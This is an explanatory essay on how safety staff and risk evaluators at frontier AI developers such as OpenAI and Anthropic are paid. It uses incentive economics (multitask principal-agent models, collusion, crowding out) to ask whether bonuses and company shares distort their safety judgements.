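# Incentives and pay for safety staff at frontier AI developers

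## How are safety staff at AI developers paid now?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their safety staff work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of these models, and may have to advise against releasing one. That advice can conflict with their own financial interests, because the company makes money when it releases a model and a good part of their pay can come as shares in the company.

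Other industries have faced this problem. Banks employ risk managers who can object to a profitable loan, accounting firms employ auditors who may have to fault the client that pays the firm's fee, and oil companies employ engineers who can stop a rig. Regulators and boards in those industries have tried to improve such people's judgement through pay, by holding back part of a bonus for years, taking money back after a scandal, putting an independent committee in charge of pay, and tying bonuses to safety measurements. Few AI developers have published pay policies like these, and it is not obvious that they should adopt them. The effect would depend on how they pay people now.

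Some safety staff build filters that catch misuse or train models to refuse dangerous requests. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research until he resigned in 2026 with a public letter about the state of the world, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Risk evaluators matter most for the question of pay, because their findings bear on whether the company trains a model further or releases it. An evaluator might give a new model hacking tasks inside a sealed computer network, count how many it completes, then repeat the test with better tools in case the first attempt understated what the model can do.

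The company then compares the result with thresholds in its own safety policy. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal group reviews the findings and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The evaluator only supplies evidence, but producing it takes a good deal of judgement. Someone has to choose how many days to spend trying to get the best performance from a model, and whether a result just under a threshold is close enough to count. Pay could plausibly influence these choices even if no one falsifies results.

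### What a pay package contains

Salary is a fixed sum for the year. A bonus is variable pay, which depends on how the employee or the company has done. At AI developers, the larger sums come as equity, which is pay in company shares or rights to shares. Equity usually takes one of two forms.

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, called the exercise price. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options at an exercise price of $1.30 when he joined in 2024. Financial Express (2026) reports this from Anthropic's prospectus, the disclosure document the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic sold those shares in November at $83 each, which put the gain on each of Rao's options at $81.70. If the share price had fallen below $1.30, the options would not have been worth exercising, because he would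 have been paying more than the shares were worth.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value as long as the share does. Companies tend to move from options to RSUs as they grow, because options with a high exercise price are less attractive to employees.

Neither kind of award belongs to the employee at once. It vests, which means that she comes to own it in instalments. A quarter of Rao's options vested after his first year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three. An opening stretch in which nothing vests goes by the name of a cliff, and its length matters a great deal to anyone who leaves early. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, warning publicly that the race to build more powerful AI endangers humanity. Anthropic employees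 had to stay six months before any stock vested, so he reportedly left with none, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He did keep his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, because vested equity goes with the person who earned it. (Coxon worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model, and was not on the safety staff.)

Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a public market, so they mostly wait for a buyback or tender offer, in which the company or outside investors offer to buy shares at a set price. In 2025, Anthropic held a buyback for people who had been there at least two years. They could each sell up to 20 percent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a larger sale in April 2026,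 selected holders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for about $4.66 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). The sale price was less than a third of the price at which the company went public seven months later. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* cites a person familiar with OpenAI's plans, who told Business Insider that the company was planning a tender offer in June 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion.

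A stock-market listing lets shareholders sell on a public market, but insiders normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes an unusually complex lock-up at Anthropic, with different release dates for founders, employees and investors. The seven co-founders must hold most of their shares for up to a year. Employees could sell 10 percent of theirs on the first day and can sell another 35 percent once the company has published its results for 2026.

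After that, most Anthropic employees may sell shares only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The US securities regulator requires at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Companies have usually applied such rules only to senior executives. A risk evaluator who learns on Monday that the company's next model has failed an important test cannot decide on Tuesday to sell, and she stays exposed to the share price for about two months afterwards.

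Three further terms come from banking, and they describe ways to make pay depend on how things turn out.

Deferral means awarding pay now but handing it over later. The delay gives problems time to appear while the employer still holds the money.

Malus means cutting or cancelling deferred pay before the employee receives it. A bank that discovers in 2026 that a manager hid losses in 2024 might cancel the unpaid part of his 2024 bonus.

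Clawback means recovering pay the employee has already received. It is harder to carry out than malus, because the employee may have spent the money and paid tax on it.

Malus and clawback both need a trigger, the event in the contract that allows the employer to act. Ordinary vesting has no such trigger for bad work, so the large unvested holdings at AI developers don't show that deferral is already in place. An unvested RSU mostly rewards staying. An employee who evaluates a model carelessly but stays for four years will collect the whole grant, just as a more careful colleague would.

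### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It filed a draft confidentially in May 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its pay comes from financial documents it showed to investors, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in late 2025.

OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee across a staff of roughly 4,000, or about $6 billion in total. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* cites the Journal's finding that this is around 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they listed. OpenAI's stock pay was expected to reach 46 percent of revenue in 2025, compared with 15 percent at Google before its listing and an average of about 6 percent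 at technology companies, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

Competition for researchers explains much of this. In the summer of 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than 20 people left OpenAI. In August OpenAI gave part of its research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, some worth millions. It also dropped its rule that employees must work six months before their equity starts to vest. OpenAI was trying to attract and keep people, but the change also affects anyone who might leave in protest. Coxon left Anthropic with no shares after four months. A new employee who left OpenAI after the same time could now keep some.

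The $1.5 million figure is a mean over everyone at the company, so it doesn't show how much safety staff receive. A few enormous grants can raise a mean substantially. As a hypothetical example, if 100 star researchers each received $20 million, they would account for a third of the $6 billion, and the average for the other 3,900 employees would drop to about $1 million. Safety staff might receive more or less than that.

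A firmer figure for a safety post is the salary of OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, who leads the work on dangerous capabilities described above. NDTV Profit reports that the company advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus equity. The reported terms do not include the size of the equity grant, but it may well be worth more than the salary, since average stock pay at OpenAI is nearly three times that amount.

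### Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus gives far more detail, though mostly about top executives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025. About three-quarters of that was equity, with $9.26 million in RSUs and $4.03 million in options. His salary was $654,167, and the remaining $4.01 million was largely personal security and proceeds of the 2025 buyback. Daniela Amodei, the president, received $16.41 million, including the same salary and equity awards. Rao received $720,250 and no new equity, though he still held most of his 14 million options. For all three, the reported components add up to roughly the reported total, which leaves no room for a cash bonus in 2025.

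The Amodeis' 2025 options vested monthly within the year. One-twelfth of their RSUs was to vest in February 2026 and the rest quarterly after that, provided the listing also went ahead. Ordinary employees have broadly similar terms. Most of their RSUs vest over four years of service and also carry what the accounts call a performance condition, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026) explains. This condition is met when the company's registration with the securities regulator takes effect for the listing, and it does not depend on an employee's own work or the safety of any model.

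Staff hold very large sums in equity, but the averages reported in the press can mislead. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 5,300 employees, with options outstanding over 1.77 billion shares and RSUs over another 1.03 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) values the whole pool at $232.5 billion, based on a price of $83 a share, or nearly $44 million per employee. This wealth built up over several years, much of it in old options with an exercise price of about $3, and the average doesn't show how the shares are divided between early employees and recent hires.

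The stock pay that Anthropic has granted but not yet counted as an expense is a closer measure of what it is still paying. This totaled $26.8 billion at the end of June, or about $5 million for each of the same 5,300 people, to be spread over the next few years. This average is also crude, but it suggests that the typical recent grant is worth millions of dollars, not tens of millions.

These values also change quickly. On November 19, its first day of trading, Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50, reached $115 and closed about 17 percent above the $83 issue price. The next morning it fell by as much as 10 percent before the market opened, as investors worried about insiders selling, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). An employee with $1 million of stock could have gained or lost more in those two days than many people earn in a year, for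 reasons unrelated to her work.

At least some safety staff also hold this equity. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a slightly better chance of humanity surviving AI, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. His remark is good evidence that he owns shares, but much weaker evidence of how people behave when a release is at stake, because nobody was offering him that trade.

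After the listing, staff can also use up to 15 percent of their pay to buy company shares at a 15 percent discount through a new purchase plan.

Severance terms matter for people whose job includes objecting, because the company may push them out. In October 2026 the three executives signed severance agreements that cover only them. If Anthropic dismisses them without cause, they receive one or two years of salary and a further 12 months of vesting on their time-based equity. An evaluator without similar protection would, on ordinary terms, lose all her unvested equity on the day she was dismissed.

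### Pay linked to safety

Anthropic has a clawback policy that lets it recover compensation after a financial restatement, which is a correction to accounts it has already published. Financial Express reports no other trigger. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have a roughly similar policy, but the required version covers only executive officers and only pay that depends on financial results. Such a policy has little to do with AI risk. If an executive hid a test result showing that a model could help build a weapon, but the company's accounts were accurate, a restatement clause would not let the company recover any pay.

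Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the company's board and is supposed to protect its mission. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair $25,000 more. Their pay may not depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and they may not buy or hold its shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). So Anthropic has already accepted, for one group of overseers, that people who oversee the company should not own part of it.

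Anthropic has not applied the same rule to its directors. Under the new policy, outside directors receive $100,000 in cash and $325,000 in stock each year. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that two of them, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan also chairs the compensation committee, which oversees executive pay, so he would be involved through both committees if Anthropic ever wanted to tie its executives' pay to safety.

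Press accounts of the prospectus do not suggest that it has done so. They report time served and the listing as the conditions, and do not describe bonuses for ordinary staff or any safety criterion in anyone's pay.

Beyond these two companies, the public record is limited because US rules require a listed company to publish the pay of its chief executive, finance chief and a few other top earners, but not how it pays a risk evaluator, whose salary and shares are included in company-wide totals. These rules have long applied to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and have applied to SpaceX, which owns xAI, since it listed in June 2026. Microsoft has disclosed that part of its senior executives' pay depends on security work, which only partly overlaps with AI safety.

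Developers may reward safety work without publishing how they do it. A manager can, and very likely does, consider the quality of an evaluator's work when deciding on her promotion or the size of her next grant. But the public record contains no stated rule for this that staff could rely on and outsiders could examine.

### An invented evaluator

None of these figures gives a risk evaluator's combined salary and equity, so the following example is hypothetical. A risk evaluator at a listed AI developer earns a salary of $400,000 and holds $1.6 million of unvested RSUs, valued at today's share price, which vest at $400,000 a year over the next four years. She has no bonus, and her contract provides for neither malus nor clawback.

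In a year when the share price doesn't change, she makes $800,000, half of it in stock. If she resigns tomorrow, she gives up $1.6 million in unvested stock, or four years' salary. If she resigns a year from now, she gives up $1.2 million, leaving aside any new grants. A 10 percent fall in the share price reduces the value of her unvested stock by $160,000, a little under five months' salary, so she has a financial interest in the success of the company whose models she judges.

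The figures are fairly modest. Her salary is well below the one OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness, and her $400,000 of stock a year is about a quarter of the average there. Her terms, however, are ordinary. If it emerges in two years that one of her evaluations missed something serious, her employer can reduce the $1.6 million only by dismissing her, which cancels whatever has not yet vested.

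## Why is safety work hard to reward with bonuses?

The evaluator in the example above has no bonus, so she earns nothing extra this year for testing a model more thoroughly. Paying more for better work succeeds in many jobs, but it tends to go wrong where the employer can measure only part of the work, as in her job.

### When the employer cannot see effort

An employer sees only the results of a safety researcher's work, which depend on both effort and luck. If she reports two serious flaws in a new model, her employer can't tell whether she searched hard or the flaws were easy to find. If she reports none, the model may be safe, or she may not have looked.

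Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work the principal can't observe. With a flat salary, the agent carries no risk but earns nothing extra by trying harder. A bonus of $50,000 for each serious flaw she finds gives her a reason to search, but it also makes her income depend on how many flaws there were to find. Most people dislike that risk and want higher average pay to accept it.

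In the standard theory, the best bonus balances the extra effort against this cost of risk. It should be small if results depend heavily on luck, and larger if the agent responds readily to money. This implies that almost any job with a usable measure of output should carry some bonus, yet many jobs pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain this mismatch in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

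### A job with two tasks

One explanation is that most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part draws attention away from the others. For example, critics of paying teachers according to their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test did not cover. These critics preferred a fixed wage with no incentive pay.

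Part of a risk evaluator's job is running tests from a list, such as an agreed set of hacking tasks, and her employer can count how many she completes. Another part is searching for failures that nobody foresaw when drawing up the list. If she searches for a month and finds nothing, her employer can't easily tell whether she searched carefully or idled.

A small model can illustrate how a bonus affects such a job. Let e1 be a safety worker's effort on listed tests and e2 her effort on searching. Suppose the tiredness and lost time from this effort add up to ½e1² + ½e2² + ½e1e2. The squared terms make each further unit of a task harder than the one before. The last term means that doing more of one task makes the other harder, since both use up the same working day.

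She also cares about the work, and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either task. The company pays her a salary plus a bonus of *a* for each unit of listed testing. Leaving the salary aside, her payoff is

(1 + a)e1 + e2 − ½e1² − ½e2² − ½e1e2

She will add effort to each task until one more unit costs her as much as it brings in. One more unit of testing brings in 1 + a and costs e1 + ½e2. One more unit of searching brings in 1 and costs e2 + ½e1. So

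e1 + ½e2 = 1 + a

e2 + ½e1 = 1

The equation for searching can be rewritten as e2 = 1 − ½e1, which means that every extra unit of testing displaces half a unit of searching. Putting this into the equation for testing gives ¾e1 = ½ + a, and therefore

e1 = (0.5 + a) / 0.75

e2 = (0.5 − 0.5a) / 0.75

With no bonus, she puts 0.67 units into each task. A bonus of 0.5 doubles her testing and halves her searching, and a bonus of 1 ends her searching. Whether the company gains depends on how much the searching was worth. The table compares a company that values a unit of searching three times as much as a unit of testing with one that values them equally.

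| Bonus (a) | Listed tests (e1) | Searching (e2) | Value if work is worth e1 + 3e2 | Value if work is worth e1 + e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The evaluator behaves the same way in both value columns. Her total effort rises by half, from 1.33 to 2, so a manager who looked at hours worked or tests completed would conclude that the bonus had worked. But if searching is worth three times as much as testing, the company has lost a quarter of the value of her work. Each extra unit of testing displaces half a unit of searching, so the bonus breaks even when searching is worth exactly twice as much as testing.

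The value columns could also show what one evaluator's work is worth to the company and to the public. Suppose a missed failure would mostly hurt people outside the company. The company might then value searching and testing equally, while the public values searching three times as much as testing. Paying the bonus would make sense for the company, but it would reduce the value of the evaluator's work to the public.

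### The general result

Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus, when the employer can measure only the first of two tasks, is

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are what the employer gains from one more unit of the measured and the unmeasured task. C12 is how much harder it gets to add effort to one task as the agent puts more into the other, while C11 and C22 are how quickly each task gets harder as the agent does more of it. r is how much the agent dislikes risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure.

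In the evaluator's case, C12 is ½ and C11 and C22 are both 1. If searching is worth three times as much as testing, the numerator is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The best bonus is therefore negative, so in theory the company should fine her for every test she runs. This is impractical because she could run tests without reporting them. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when an agent can lower her measured performance at no cost, the best bonus can be zero, even for a useful task that the employer measures perfectly.

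If the tasks are equally valuable, the top line is 0.5. The table shows the value of her work rising until the bonus reaches 1, but it leaves out the burden of the effort on her, which the company has to make up for if it wants her to stay. Raising the bonus from 0 to 1 adds 0.67 to the value of the work, but the extra effort leaves her worse off by the same 0.67 before counting the bonus, so there is no net gain to share. The best bonus is 0.5 if she doesn't mind risk, but only 0.125 if r times σ² is 4.

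The example assumes that testing and searching compete for her time, which makes C12 positive. They might instead help each other, if software written for the listed tests also made searching quicker, or if running routine tests gave her ideas about where to look. C12 would then be negative, and a bonus for testing would increase both. A company could find out which is the case by checking whether exploratory work rises or falls when the load of routine tests increases.

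Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a contractor who can divide his effort however he likes between finishing on time, which is measurable, and courtesy and attention to detail, which are not. The job is worthless without some courtesy and attention to detail. The best contract then pays no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because any bonus would lead him to put all his effort into meeting the deadline. On a flat fee, he still works as much as he finds agreeable, and he is willing to divide his effort as the homeowner asks because he has no preference between the tasks.

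This example probably exaggerates the danger for risk evaluators, since few of them would drop all unmeasured work for a tiny bonus. But it does illustrate a benefit of flat pay, which leaves employees free to follow instructions about priorities. A manager who asks for two days a week of open-ended searching is more likely to get that if the other three days don't pay better.

Pay practice fits the theory fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive. A franchisee owns the business and loses money if its long-term value falls, so the chain can give him strong incentives to sell. A hired manager with the same incentives might neglect the restaurant. Prendergast (1999), surveying research on incentives, also found recent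 evidence that employees shift their effort towards whatever they are paid for. The theory predicts that employers will rarely tie pay in complex jobs to an explicit formula. None of this evidence concerns safety staff, but their work seems complex.

### When the measure rewards the wrong effort

So far the company has measured testing correctly, but a bonus can also fail because the measure behind it doesn't quite match what the employer wants. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts of this kind generally fall short of the best possible result, even when the employee doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective.

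For a bonus to work well, effort has to raise the measure most when effort is most valuable, so it isn't enough for the measure to agree with the objective on average. The employee often knows when effort is most valuable, while the employer does not.

Suppose an evaluator's bonus depends on how many flaws she records. She spends half her weeks on a small, fairly harmless model, where a unit of effort finds four flaws worth 1 in total, and the other half on the company's most capable model, where it finds one flaw worth 4. Over the year, the number of flaws per unit of effort and their value both average 2.5, so the measure might look sound. But the bonus pays her four times as much for effort on the harmless model. If her cost of effort is ½e², where e is effort, she will work four times as hard on that model, while the company would want her to work four times as hard on the capable one.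 Even at the best bonus rate, about 0.47 per flaw, the scheme achieves only 22 percent of the net value that a perfect measure would.

Better record-keeping would not reduce the distortion, because she already counts the flaws correctly. The company can, however, reduce the effect of luck by averaging over more tests or a longer period.

Employees can also raise a number without doing the work. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students the answers to a state test in order to improve her own rating, in a case that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite. An evaluator paid per flaw would not have to cheat so openly. She could record one underlying problem as five. (A later section deals with the safety measures that AI developers could actually use.)

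One way around a distorted measure is to let a manager judge the work as a whole. A manager can notice that someone spent the year on easy models, or that a search that found nothing was ingenious. But an employee cannot easily prove to a court that her work was good, so the firm can call it poor and withhold her bonus. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) show that more accurate objective measures can sometimes justify putting more weight on judgement too. Better measures make the continuing relationship with employees more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word.

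A manager could be unusually tempted to withhold a risk evaluator's bonus, since her best work may be a finding that delays a release. Someone who has just missed a launch date because of that finding is poorly placed to judge whether she deserves a reward for it.

### When she gains by hiding what she finds

A risk evaluator's job includes reporting on the work of others, who may lose money because of what she reports. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) is the standard economic model of this situation. It has an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence about how easy the worker's job is. The worker gains if the evidence stays hidden, because he can then work less and blame the conditions. So he is willing to give the supervisor part of his gain in return for her silence.

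The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for evidence, but the reward must be at least as large as any bribe the worker would offer her to bury it. Suppose the team building a model will share $600,000 if it ships in June, and the evaluator finds a flaw that would delay it until September. The team would in principle give up almost $600,000 to keep her quiet. The bribe could take the form of favours, such as supporting her promotion or continuing to treat her as a helpful colleague rather than the person who cost everyone a bonus. If these favours are worth half as much to her as they cost the team, the company would have to offer her $300,000 to report the flaw.

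A reward of $300,000 for each serious flaw would encourage false alarms. The supervisor in Tirole's model can suppress evidence but cannot make it up. A risk evaluator has more latitude, because somebody has to decide whether a worrying result is serious. It may be cheaper for the company to cut the team's launch bonus, which leaves the team with less to offer the evaluator.

A supervisor might also accept a payment to stop monitoring, which leaves her with no result to misreport. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to this case. At an AI developer, this might mean agreeing to three days of testing when three weeks would have been appropriate. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the owner can ignore this kind of deal if monitoring takes few resources and is likely to produce information. Listed tests may well meet that condition,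 but an open-ended search is slow and usually finds nothing, so the owner can't rely on their finding there.

All of this assumes that the company's leaders want to know about the model's flaws. If they would rather release it without knowing, they have no reason to outbid the team.

### Staff who care about the mission

The case for a flat salary in the worked example depends on the evaluator getting some satisfaction from her work. If she got none, she would do nothing for a flat salary, whereas a bonus of 1 would at least make her run one unit of listed tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar point. Economists had usually assumed that nobody works without incentive pay, which does little harm in a model with one task. With several tasks, the effort people put in without incentive pay can matter a great deal.

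*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organisations such as public bureaucracies and private nonprofits, whose staff often believe in the organisation's mission. When employer and employee want the same thing, the employer has less need for strong financial incentives, so hiring people who share the mission partly replaces paying bonuses.

Unlike a bonus, an evaluator's satisfaction in her work can improve work that nobody can measure. If her satisfaction doubled from 1 to 2 per unit of each task, with no bonus, her effort on both testing and searching would double to 1.33. At a company for which searching is worth three times as much as testing, the value of her work would double from 2.67 to 5.33, which no bonus for listed tests could achieve.

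Besley and Ghatak's setting fits AI developers only in part, because they are profit-seeking companies, but some employ people who are worried about AI, such as Drake Thomas at Anthropic. However, staff and their employer may stop sharing a mission. An evaluator may join because she wants dangerous models stopped, then find that her employer mainly wants them finished. She would still be motivated, but no longer to do quite what the company asks, and she might leave.

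Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching people to organisations by mission can make those organisations more resistant to change. A team of evaluators who all joined to prevent one danger, such as AI models helping people make biological weapons, might be slow to start work on another.

### Do bonuses crowd out motivation?

The model adds the bonus to the evaluator's own interest in the work. Psychologists have long suspected that money can reduce that interest, an effect known as crowding out. The effect would not have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of a bonus. At the company that values testing and searching equally, a bonus of 0.5 did some good. But if it also reduced the evaluator's satisfaction from 1 to below 0.75 per unit, her work would be worth less than with no bonus.

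Edward Deci ran one of the first experiments on how pay affects motivation, in *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971). Students solved block puzzles over three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them $1 per puzzle. In each session he left the room for eight minutes and recorded whether they kept working on the puzzle when they could have read a magazine instead. The paid students spent less of this free time on the puzzle in the third session, after the payments stopped, than in the first, while the others spent slightly more. With only 24 students, the result was suggestive rather than firm.

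Many similar experiments followed, and reviewers have disagreed about what they show. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 of them in *Reinforcement, Reward, and Intrinsic Motivation* (1994) and found no general loss of motivation, but they did find a loss when people expected a tangible reward simply for doing the task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected rewards reduced motivation more widely, including rewards for doing well, while praise increased it. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, since people have little interest in a dull task to lose. If they are right, bonuses are more likely to crowd out motivation for open-ended searching than for routine tests.

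Most of these experiments measured what people did after the reward had ended. When a company pays a bonus every year, the money is still there to make up for any lost interest. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested people while the payment was in force. They gave students a fixed fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and offered some of them a further sum for each correct answer. Students with no bonus got about 28 right. Those offered a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer got only about 23, while those offered one shekel or three got about 34.

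*Will There Be Blood?* (2012), by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, covers nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. It reports no sign that rewards put donors off. Donations rose when organisers offered rewards, and rose more when the rewards were worth more. The share of people ineligible to donate did not rise. But much of the increase came from donors who skipped a neighbouring drive that offered no reward. So even without crowding out, the rewards moved effort from unrewarded places to rewarded ones, as they did for the evaluator.

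The experiments involved activities such as solving puzzles and donating blood, which are very different from the work of a professional with a large salary and millions of dollars in stock. They make crowding out a reasonable worry about bonuses for safety staff, especially small bonuses for work they already enjoy, but they don't establish that a substantial bonus would make such people work less. The objection that bonuses divert effort is better supported, and it applies even when a bonus doesn't reduce someone's motivation.

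### When a flat salary is better

A flat salary is likely to work better than a bonus for an evaluator who spends much of her time looking for unforeseen failures. She would do a fair amount of this work without a bonus, it is worth far more than an extra routine test, and routine tests take time away from it. The case for a flat salary is stronger if the measure available for setting a bonus rewards easy findings, or if her manager stands to lose when she succeeds. It is weaker if she has little interest in the work, because she would then do very little of either task on a flat salary. The company would do better to replace her or, if it can't, to pay for the tests it can count.

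Employers have some influence over these conditions. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers can benefit from dividing jobs by how measurable the tasks are, giving the easiest tasks to monitor to one employee and the hardest to another. A developer could pay one evaluator a bonus for completing listed tests accurately and on time, and pay a colleague a flat salary to search for unlisted problems. The bonus could not draw the colleague away from searching, because she would not run any listed tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks can't be separated, such as working fast and working carefully. An evaluator running a listed test still has to judge whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because she set up the test badly, and a bonus for speed could make her less inclined to check.

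A company can also protect work it cannot measure by limiting what other work its employees take on. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict outside activities most tightly in jobs where performance is hard to reward. A developer that pays a safety employee a flat salary might therefore keep her off launch projects that carry bonuses.

A bonus makes most sense for work that is routine and easy to check, where doing more of it improves safety and the employee has no other important task to neglect. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after every model update may come close to this, at least if someone else checks a sample of the results.

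## Should the people who judge a model's risks own shares in its developer?

A risk evaluator on a flat salary still has incentive pay if she holds her employer's shares. The shares can unintentionally penalize her for bad news, because they will probably lose value if she finds something serious enough to stop a release.

The argument for paying staff who judge a model's risks in cash is that owning shares gives them a financial reason not to raise the alarm. A developer's share price depends on its continuing to build and release models, so these staff lose money when they warn against a release. The company could avoid this conflict by paying them the same amount in cash. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder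 LLC’*.

### What a warning costs her

A hypothetical evaluator has a salary of $400,000 and $1.6 million of unvested stock. If her finding cuts the share price by 5 percent, she loses $80,000, or a fifth of her salary. A 20 percent fall would cost her $320,000. If she had also kept $3.4 million of older shares, the 5 percent fall would cost her $250,000. But most findings lead to more testing or a better filter and never reach investors, so they cost her nothing.

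Keeping quiet can also lose her money. Suppose she hides a danger that comes to light two years later, when half of her stock has vested. If she sold those shares as they vested, she still has $800,000 exposed. A 30 percent fall would cost her $240,000, three times what she would have lost by giving the warning. Keeping quiet would pay only if she put the chance of discovery below one in three. The table shows the results under different assumptions, excluding new grants and any other change in the share price.

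| Fall if she warns now | Her loss | Fall if the danger emerges in two years | Her loss | Keeping quiet pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $80,000 | 10% | $80,000 | 100% |
| 5% | $80,000 | 30% | $240,000 | 33% |
| 5% | $80,000 | 60% | $480,000 | 17% |
| 20% | $320,000 | 60% | $480,000 | 67% |

So shares give her a reason to report a danger that is likely to surface soon and hurt the company badly, such as a model that leaks customers' data. They give her much less reason to report unlikely disasters, which are a large part of what evaluators look for. If a disaster that would wipe out the company has a 2 percent chance of happening, it would cost her only $16,000 on average, while warning of it would cost her $80,000. And she can't lose more than her whole holding, however many people are hurt. Zvi, a blogger who covers AI, makes a related point when he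 says that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Some research on executives suggests that owning stock makes people more cautious. Kellogg Insight's *How Risk Aversion Motivates Executives* reports David Matsa and Todd Gormley's argument that managers avoid risky decisions to protect their own pay, and that stock can encourage this. An evaluator with most of her wealth in one company might therefore fear a disaster more than the averages above imply. But she would have to fear it a great deal to give up $80,000 to avoid a 2 percent chance of losing $800,000, so the choice that protects her savings here differs from the one that protects the public.

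### Do shares change people's judgement?

Some employees who hold shares reply that the money hardly affects them. They say they care much more about how AI turns out than about their own wealth, and that they don't think about the share price when they argue for something that would cost the company money. They may be right, but people often fail to notice what influences them, so their own accounts are fairly weak evidence.

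A better objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that other pressures may bias them more. An evaluator's friends may all work in AI, she may enjoy the status of her job, and she may not want to upset colleagues she likes. Cash pay would change none of this, and she could still lose her salary if she annoyed her manager. This is a good reason not to expect too much from cash pay. But a company can change a pay contract much more easily than an employee's social life, so it may still make sense to remove the bias from shares first, even if it is smaller.

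Other professions differ on whether overseers should have a stake. US rules bar accountants from owning shares in a company they audit, and a federal judge must step aside from a case if she owns even one share in a party to it. Company directors usually receive stock. *Skin in the Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes research on outside directors at US public companies between 2008 and 2021, and suggests that equity might give them the right incentives to oversee managers. Earlier research had linked sudden crashes in share prices to delays in disclosing bad news. A director who owns shares has a reason to push for disclosure before bad news builds up.

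This reasoning applies only in part to evaluators. When the share price crashes, a director who owns shares loses money along with the shareholders she is supposed to protect. A risk evaluator is also supposed to protect people outside the company, and the value of her shares doesn't fall in proportion to their losses.

### A costly warning is easier to believe

Perhaps the best objection to paying evaluators in cash is that their warnings are more credible if they lose money by giving them. Executives may suspect that an evaluator who owns no stock is being overcautious, but if she owns as much as they do, they know that she wouldn't warn them lightly.

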